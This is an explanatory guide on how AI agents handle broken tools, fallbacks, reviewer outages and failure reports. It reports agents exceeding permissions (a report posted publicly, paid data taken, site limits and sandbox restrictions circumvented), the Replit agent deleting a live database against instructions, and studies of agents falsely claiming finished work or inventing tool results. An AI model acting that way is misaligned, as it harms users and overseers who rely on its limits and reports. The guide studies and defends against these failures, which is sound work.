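"Permissions" here means what the user or company has authorised, which may be much less than the agent's passwords and tools would let it do. In the case at Anthropic where an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude turned to a public code-sharing site. That site would also have stored the report, but it wasn't an equivalent tool because anyone could have read the report there, while the internal drive served people at the company.

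Using another internal drive with the same readers would have passed the test, as would keeping the file on the computer and asking where to put it. Anthropic says auto mode's reviewer now has explicit rules for secrets and confidential information, including where an agent may share each.

A developer can also settle the substitutes before anything fails. For the report, the rules might be:

```
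upload_report
  first:   retry up to 3 times
  then:    use the backup drive, if it has the same readers
  then:    keep the file where it is and ask the user
  never:   use a destination with more readers
```

A list like this covers only the failures the developer foresaw. Asking the user is a helpful default for any other failure, because agents are most likely to exceed their permissions when they have to invent a fallback.

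It can be harder to judge whether a fallback changes the goal. An aisle seat on the next flight could be slightly worse than what the user wanted, or it could defeat the purpose if they can't sit there comfortably. If the user might prefer no result to the substitute, the agent should ask first.

### Restrictions that agents treat as faults

A login page, a fee or a request limit can stop an agent just as a broken server can. But these restrictions are working as their owners intended, so the agent should look for a permitted alternative, ask for access or stop.

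Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or payment, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

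Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the intrusions it had disclosed in July and September. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

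Taking the paid data without paying is the clearest failure of the fallback test. Finding the data may have been what the task required, so the goal hadn't changed, but nobody had given the agent permission to take it for free. Low impact is a weak defence, since the same behaviour could do far more damage on a site that holds medical records. Anthropic noticed these cases during testing and internal use, so they can't be used to estimate how often Claude does this.

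When an agent tries a forbidden workaround, a harness can block the attempt and let the agent continue, as auto mode usually does, or end the run. Anthropic has chosen to end the run when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. According to Anthropic, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending an ordinary coding task after one false alarm would waste a lot of work, but letting an agent look for another way out of a sandbox gives it another chance to escape.

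Models sometimes try to stop on their own, as Anthropic notes they did in some of the cybersecurity incidents it assessed in September. A harness can make this easier by giving the agent a tool for ending the run and stating a reason, and by recording the result as a valid outcome.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules and ranks human control above finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft should guide the company's models from 2027. Microsoft hadn't yet used it in training, so it is evidence of what the company wants rather than of how its models behave.

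A model often can't tell an outdated rule from a deliberate one. A firewall may block a site because someone forgot to update a list, and a model that gives up at once is then less useful than one that finds a way through. But someone who can change the rule can usually find out whether the block is deliberate, and correcting the list also helps the next agent that needs the site.

A written rule won't be enough if training rewards only finished tasks and so produces the compliance bias that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe. A developer who wants a model to fail properly has to reward it for doing so, even when a workaround would have produced the right answer.

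### How agents respond to a tool that stays broken

AGENTABSTAIN tests whether agents give up on a tool when they should. In the blocked version of its tool-failure tasks, a tool the agent needs, such as an identity check, keeps returning errors. Repeating the same call can't help, because Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed every tool to return the same result when the arguments and simulated environment are unchanged.

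If the task would change something, the agent passes the broken version only if it avoids making the change and tells the user that it is refusing or needs an answer. An agent that stops without explaining why fails, even though it has done no harm.

When an identity check broke, Opus 4.7 relied on the account record instead. Even if the record was an acceptable substitute, the agent should have asked the user first, because the user had made the check a condition of cancelling the trip.

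Lia and Dipta measured almost the opposite skill, finishing a task despite an error. The best models they tested did this very well, while models on average got little more than half of AGENTABSTAIN's tool-failure pairs right. The two experiments used different models and scoring, so this doesn't show that giving up is harder than recovering, but a developer should test both. The tests should include some faults that disappear after one retry and some that don't, so that an agent can't score well by always persisting or always giving up.

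A useful set of tests for the travel agent would therefore cover four failures. If a search fails once but would work the second time, the agent should retry it. If a search never works, the agent should return a partial result or stop. If a booking succeeds but its confirmation gets lost, the agent should check whether the booking went through before trying again. If an identity check stays broken, the agent should leave the trip unchanged.

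### Switching to another model

The model can fail too, for example when its provider has an outage. Suppose an application can use models from two providers, each available 99.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.0025% of the time (0.005²). Two models from the same provider are more likely to go down together, so falling back to a smaller model from the same provider helps more with high demand or cost than with an outage.

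Providers also switch models when nothing has failed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that when Anthropic's safeguards flag a request to Claude Fable 5 as work on developing frontier language models, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic had just made this switch visible after criticism. A developer's harness should treat such a switch differently from an outage, because retrying until the stronger model answers, or rewording the request to avoid the safeguard, would bypass a restriction.

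A replacement model can be as capable as the original but less careful. Based on the AGENTABSTAIN results, an application that switched from Claude Opus 4.7 to Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail to stop on about 14 more of every 100 blocked tasks. The models' overall scores would not have revealed this difference, because they are almost identical.

Changing models halfway through a task adds risks of its own. The new model may accept less text, so the harness may have to shorten the history and could lose a condition the customer set at the start. It may also lack the first model's private reasoning, and so repeat a search or misunderstand why an earlier step failed. A sensible handover looks like this:

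1. Wait until no tool call is running, and save a checkpoint.
2. Give the new model the original request, the user's conditions, and a list of the actions that have succeeded, failed or have an unknown outcome.
3. Keep the same permission rules, approvals and remaining budget.
4. Limit a weaker model to read-only tools, or require a person's approval before it changes anything.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues' method of running alternatives from a saved state would also suit this problem. A developer could stop a set of runs halfway, continue each one once with the original model and once with the replacement, and compare the results. This would separate the effect of the switch from the difficulty of the tasks, particularly if some runs also used the replacement from the start.

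### Failing open and failing closed

The approval service or reviewer model can also be unavailable. A system fails open if it then lets actions through without the check, and fails closed if it blocks them. An electrically locked fire exit should fail open in a power cut, while a bank vault should fail closed. The terms are easy to confuse with those for circuit breakers, where an "open" breaker stops calls.

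Agent products differ in whether their safeguards fail open or closed. Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default, because commands run without it if a required component is missing. The confirmation gate in Strands Agents fails closed, because it cancels the tool call unless it receives a clear yes.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous and that a working reviewer catches 83% of them. If the harness blocks every action while the reviewer is down, it holds up 9,990 harmless actions for every 8.3 dangerous ones that the reviewer would have caught, or about 1,200 to one. The length of the outage doesn't change this ratio. If each hold-up lasts a minute, preventing one dangerous action means about 20 hours of waiting. That is worthwhile if the action would have deleted a company's live database, but not if it would have deleted a temporary file.

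The calculation assumes that dangerous actions are no more common during outages than at other times. This is reasonable for an agent's mistakes but not for attacks. If a system fails open, an attacker has a reason to overload the reviewer, or wait for it to go down, before attacking.

For a coding assistant, the case for failing open is that outages would otherwise stop paid work over commands that are nearly all harmless. Programmers who keep losing time this way may turn off the checks permanently, which would be worse than a few minutes without them. The case for failing closed is that most of the work doesn't depend on the reviewer. The agent can keep reading files, editing them and running tests in its sandbox while riskier actions wait.

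Failing closed seems better for a coding assistant, provided that the sandbox still works and only actions outside it have to wait. The harness could ask the programmer to approve those actions, but approval is a weaker check than it looks, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught few of the planted commands. It suits one urgent command better than all the commands that accumulate during a long outage.

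In a medical or emergency service, delay can be dangerous. Suppose an agent monitors patients' readings and a reviewer has to approve its alerts. If the reviewer is down while a patient's oxygen level is falling, the alert should go out anyway, because the patient could die if it is blocked, and a false alert would take only a few minutes of a nurse's time. Failing open, or sending alerts without review, is still risky because a faulty agent could hide a real alert among hundreds of unchecked ones, so the harness needs to group repeats and limit the less urgent alerts.

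An agent that can change a drug dose should fail closed, meaning that it blocks the change when a tool or model fails. A wrong dose can do irreversible harm, and clinicians can still adjust the dose through their usual procedure. Failing closed is right as long as that procedure works without the agent. If the hospital has come to depend on the agent and nobody is available to take over, blocking the change may be as dangerous as allowing it.

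The setting should therefore belong to each action, not to the whole application:

| Action while the reviewer is down | Response |
|---|---|
| Edit a backed-up project file | Continue |
| Push code to a shared server | Wait, or ask the programmer if it is urgent |
| Alert a nurse to a falling oxygen level | Send it |
| Change a drug dose | Block it and call a clinician |

Letting the alert through doesn't break the rule against widening permissions if the hospital decided in advance that alerts may go out unreviewed. Hospitals use a similar arrangement for patient records, often called "break-glass" access, which lets staff open a restricted record in an emergency but requires them to justify it afterwards. An agent doesn't gain this authority by deciding for itself that the situation is an emergency.

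Developers also need to test these settings, because a mistake in code that runs only during an outage can go unnoticed for months. One simple test is to turn off the reviewer in a copy of the system and request each kind of action. The test should also cover late and unreadable replies, since a harness that blocks actions when the reviewer is unreachable may still treat a garbled reply as approval.

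## Telling the user truthfully what failed

When part of a task fails, the user has to decide what to do next, often with only the agent's report to rely on. A customer who reads that "the rebooking failed" may set off for the airport to catch the old flight. If the agent has already cancelled that flight, they may not find out until they reach the check-in desk.

### What a truthful report contains

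A truthful report states what the user asked for, what the agent did, what it didn't do, how things now stand, anything it substituted, and what the user can do next. A bad report on the cancelled flight might look like this:

```
I'm sorry, I couldn't complete your rebooking. There were no window
seats on the next flight. Would you like me to try a later one?
```

Every sentence could be true, but most people would take a failed rebooking to mean that they still have the old flight. A better report would be:

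```
You don't have a flight at the moment. I cancelled your 09:40 before
looking for a new seat, then found no window seat on the 13:15.
```

You asked for:  A window seat on the next flight
Done:           Cancelled booking TX4821. The airline owes you $250.
Not done:       I haven't booked a new flight.
Substitution:   The live seat map was down, so I used a list from 08:45.
                A window seat may have come free since then.
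Not known:      Whether the airline can restore your old booking
You can:        1. Take aisle seat 14C on the 13:15 for $310
                2. Have me ask the airline to restore the 09:40
                3. Speak to our staff
```

This report opens with the fact the customer most needs. It also makes clear that the agent chose to cancel first, which the bad report obscures by attributing the failure to the lack of seats. The "not known" line matters because a customer who saw only "done" and "not done" could assume the agent had confirmed everything else.

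### Five ways to mislead the user

| Fault | Flight example | False statement or omission |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a success that didn't happen | "You're booked on the 13:15," when no booking exists | False |
| Inventing a tool's result | "Window seats cost $340," when the search returned nothing | False |
| Giving a wrong cause | "Your fare doesn't allow changes," when the search timed out | False |
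| Hiding a substitution | Listing free seats without mentioning that the list is old | Omission, or false if the agent calls the list current |
| Announcing a refusal after the act | "I haven't changed anything because your instructions conflict," after cancelling | False, or an omission if the agent declines to rebook and doesn't mention the cancellation |

False statements and omissions need different checks. A checker can find false statements by searching the log of tool calls for support for each claim in the report. AGENTABSTAIN used this check to catch agents that announced a refusal after acting. A checker can find omissions by searching the report for each important event in the log. The bad report above would pass the first check but fail the second.

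An agent can also report damage truthfully but be wrong about whether it can be undone. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent admitted the deletion but said that a rollback couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could recover in minutes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

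### How often agents claim work they haven't done

Agents more recent than the 2025 Replit agent also give false reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review every file in a collection, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and explain what their review had covered. Nothing was broken, and the files fitted within each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output.

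The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8% falsely claimed to be complete, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and only 19.6% admitted it. The table shows some of the models, with 100 runs each except for Gemini, which had 40 because it refused three of the five tasks:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
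|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

Grok misled the user in about three quarters of its incomplete reviews, mostly by omission, so a test that counted only false statements would make it look by far the most honest. In each of its incomplete reviews, Opus either admitted the gap or made a false claim.

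The false claims also hid defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users at least knew about the gap.

These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. The researchers made the collections large and spread out because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

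*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from developers' real work sessions with records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%), a lower but still substantial rate. Many of these claims had some basis in what the agent had done. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the developer's proposed change still had conflicts.

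Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, 13% misreported something in the log, 12% gave a faulty technical explanation and 8% credited work to the wrong place or version. A claim could belong to more than one group. These shares depend on what users notice. A developer soon finds out when a fix doesn't work, but may never check an agent's explanation of why the old code failed.

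Customer-service agents make false claims too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated conversations with models from late 2025 and early 2026. In one, an airline agent announced a $686 refund that the database didn't show. Agents claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failed conversations. The share was 45% for the airline and 47% for a shop, but only 3% for a telephone company, where the simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked. The telephone tasks differ in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

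### Broken tools and missing inputs

An agent is much more likely to report a failure if the tool reports it too. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, for facts that only a tool could provide, such as a bank balance, and made every tool call fail. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool hadn't supplied or gave a false reason for not answering. The main comparison covers 688 questions:

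| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error or a time-out | 0% |
| "OK", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", with the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| "OK", with out-of-date information | 18.6% |
| "OK", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value redacted | 45.3% |

Overall, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. Almost all of these presented a value, and only about one of the 688 answers gave a false reason instead. But the count includes answers that repeated the tool's garbled text or redaction mark as if it were the balance. A user would notice that something was wrong with "your balance is [REDACTED]", so the 45.3% overstates how many people such answers would deceive. Reading missing data as zero is more dangerous, because zero is a believable balance.

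Even when an error message is clear, a model may misreport the failure if the user wants a particular answer. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), Zhu, Xie and colleagues showed six models a plainly failed tool call, such as a crashed test run, and asked for a reply to the user. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of replies claimed a success that the evidence didn't support. In the three models tested first, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate was near zero when the request was neutral or urgent, but 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers. Those tasks account for about 60% of the three models' false claims. The rate was also high when users asked the agent to conceal the failure. The two studies are therefore consistent, since both suggest that a visible error usually leads to an honest report unless the user pushes for something else.

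Anthropic tests for similar faults before it releases a model. Its input-hallucination tests, described in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, check whether a model claims to have tools it lacks or invents the contents of missing inputs. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% on one set and 91.8% on the other, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), so it failed about one time in ten. In another test, the model summarises a prewritten record of coding work containing failures that a user would probably miss. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the June models' summaries were dishonest 4.6% of the time, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

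Fable 5 did far worse in the file reviews, where three quarters of its incomplete reviews misled the user. This may be because the record shows a failed test but not a file the agent never opened. To notice the gap, the agent has to compare the files it read with those it was asked to read.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. It also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often complies when a developer instructs it to say something false that it considers fairly harmless. An agent built on the model may therefore comply if a company tells it to keep bad news from customers.

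Models may also behave differently in tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, and that the company says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. The study of developers' sessions avoids this problem because nobody was testing those agents.

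### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

When Lemkin asked the Replit agent why it had deleted the database, it replied that it had "panicked" after seeing empty query results. This answer is poor evidence of the cause. A model answers such a question by producing text that fits the conversation, and "I panicked" is how a person might explain a rash mistake. The agent could have given the same answer if a misread instruction or something else had caused the deletion. The log can confirm that the queries came back empty and that the deletion followed, but not that one caused the other.

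Models also guess at the causes of failures outside themselves. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an application played no sound. A subagent suggested that one audio component might not be receiving data, but the final report stated as fact that this component produced silent output. Later tests bypassed several components at once, so they couldn't show which was at fault. If the developer had believed the report, they could have spent hours replacing a working part. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article on Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, also lists guesses presented as facts among the model's recurring failures.

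A model's admission isn't much better evidence, because the model may agree with a user who is mistaken. Yang and colleagues started with 395 claims that agents had made and then withdrawn, but for 56 of them, they couldn't tell from the records what had happened.

An agent's explanation of a failure can still help a developer look for the cause. If an agent says that the airline rejected the request because of the fare type, a developer can send the same request with a different fare type and see whether the result changes. Until someone has run that test, the report should describe the fare type as a possible cause.

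### Building the report from the log

Since the harness runs the tool calls, it can record what happened without relying on the model's account:

1. For each call, the harness records the arguments, the result, the time, and whether the outcome is a success, a failure or unknown. It also records every substitute tool or model, and includes the subagents' calls.
2. The harness fills in the factual parts of the report from this record, such as which booking the agent cancelled.
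3. The model adds a short explanation and marks any guesses.
4. A checker looks for support in the record for each claim. It then looks in the report for each change, failure and substitution.
5. If the two don't match, the model gets one chance to correct the explanation. If it fails, the harness sends only the factual parts.

For some tasks, the check doesn't need a model. In a file review, the harness can compare the list of files with the ones the agent opened and add a line such as "read 31 of 44 files". This would have exposed every false claim of a full review in the experiment by Smyth and colleagues.

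Giving the model a set place to report failure also reduces dishonest answers. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to begin each answer with a line declaring the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED", which cut the rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. When they told the model to check the tool's output but gave it no way to declare failure, the rate was 6.5%. They also examined the prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

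Zhu and colleagues compared a general instruction to be open about failures with a format that had separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. The table shows the share of replies that falsely claimed success:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to be open | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
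| All six models | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

Every tool in both experiments failed, so a model that always reported failure would have scored perfectly. Before adopting either format, a developer should test it on both failed and successful calls and count how often the model reports a failure that didn't happen.

Comparing the report with the log is harder to automate when the report is free text. Advani had five models, all from 2025 or earlier, judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with a checklist or the full task description, largely because the judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83 on new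 tasks.

Newer models seem to do better, at least when they check individual claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs and asked for any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they also gave it their list of common faults, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. But the same team wrote the list and labelled the claims, so part of the improvement may come from learning the team's standards. In one false alarm, the model flagged a claim about a file that a standard installation command normally creates, because nobody had confirmed that the file was there.

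### When the log itself is wrong

A report can match the log and still be false. Suppose the airline's system returns "OK" to the cancellation request but never processes it. The harness records a success, the model reports one, and the checker finds that they agree. The customer keeps a booking they think they have cancelled, and perhaps pays for both seats.

Several of the sessions Yang and colleagues examined had this problem. In one, an agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported it as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed for the older version, which was still running. In another, an agent raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page. The edit succeeded but had no effect because the page still requested 100.

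The harness can guard against this by checking the effect through a separate call. After `cancel_booking` returns "OK", the harness can look up booking TX4821 and report the cancellation only if it is gone. If the booking is still there, the outcome is unknown. For a deployment, the harness should compare the version running with the version the agent sent. These checks require an extra call or two, so they make most sense for irreversible actions and anything the user will rely on.

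A developer can also have the harness catch silent failures before the model reads them. If a balance should be a number, the harness can reject `[REDACTED]` or an empty field and return an error instead. Sethi and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. It is promising because the model in their study reported explicit errors honestly. The check won't catch a value that has the right form but is wrong, such as yesterday's balance with today's date.

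### How much to tell the user

A complete log is truthful, but hardly anyone will read it. An agent that made 200 calls may have retried 15 of them with no effect on the outcome, and listing them all could make the user miss the one cancellation that matters. The report can start with the current situation and anything the user has to decide, then link to the log for the rest. Retries that succeeded can stay in the log. Changes the user didn't ask for, substitutions and unknown outcomes belong in the visible part, even in a short report.

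Sometimes the full reason for a failure would reveal a security rule or someone else's data. If a shop's fraud check blocks a refund, telling the customer the exact threshold would help the next fraudster stay below it. The agent can say, "I can't approve this refund automatically, so a member of staff will review it." The customer doesn't learn the threshold but still knows where the refund stands and what happens next. Blaming a broken payment system would also protect the rule, but it would be false and might lead the customer to keep trying. Raw error messages need similar care because they can contain passwords or other customers' names.

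Companies may also worry that admitting uncertainty makes a product seem unreliable. A vague warning on every answer probably does, and users can't tell from it which part to check. A specific warning, such as "I haven't confirmed that the airline received the cancellation", gives them something to act on. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the share of replies that people rated as useful rose from 74.9% to 98.8% with the four fields, so being honest about the failure didn't make the replies less useful.

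False reassurance causes problems beyond the original failure. Yang and colleagues found that after a developer challenged a false claim, resolving it took another 4.3 messages from the developer on average. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. Much of this dissatisfaction was presumably about the broken work itself. An honest report wouldn't have fixed the work, but it would have saved the developer from discovering the problem alone.

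### Telling users about a change of model

When an application switches models, the user can't see the change unless the application displays a notice. The replacement model may not be able to report the switch, because its only input is the conversation, which may not show which model wrote the earlier messages. The harness should add the notice because it made the switch.

Users don't need an alert for every switch between models. Many applications send simple requests to a cheaper model, and a small label on the answer is enough if the result is much the same. The application should give a clear notice if the user chose or paid for a particular model, if the new model is weaker at the task, or if the new model is about to do something irreversible. For example, a travel application could tell the user, "Our main model is unavailable, so a smaller one compared these fares. It can't make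 bookings. You can wait for the main model or speak to our staff." If the switch happened partway through a task, the application should also tell the user which model did each part, so that they know what to check.

Disclosure is more contentious when a safeguard causes the switch. If the application shows a notice, someone probing the safeguard can reword a request until the notice disappears. But hiding the switch, as Anthropic did at first when it switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, also affects people whose requests were harmless. A researcher comparing models could attribute the weaker model's mistakes to the stronger one, and a programmer could waste hours rewriting a prompt that wasn't the problem. An application can name the model that answered without revealing what triggered the safeguard, which gives honest users most of the information they need and attackers much less.
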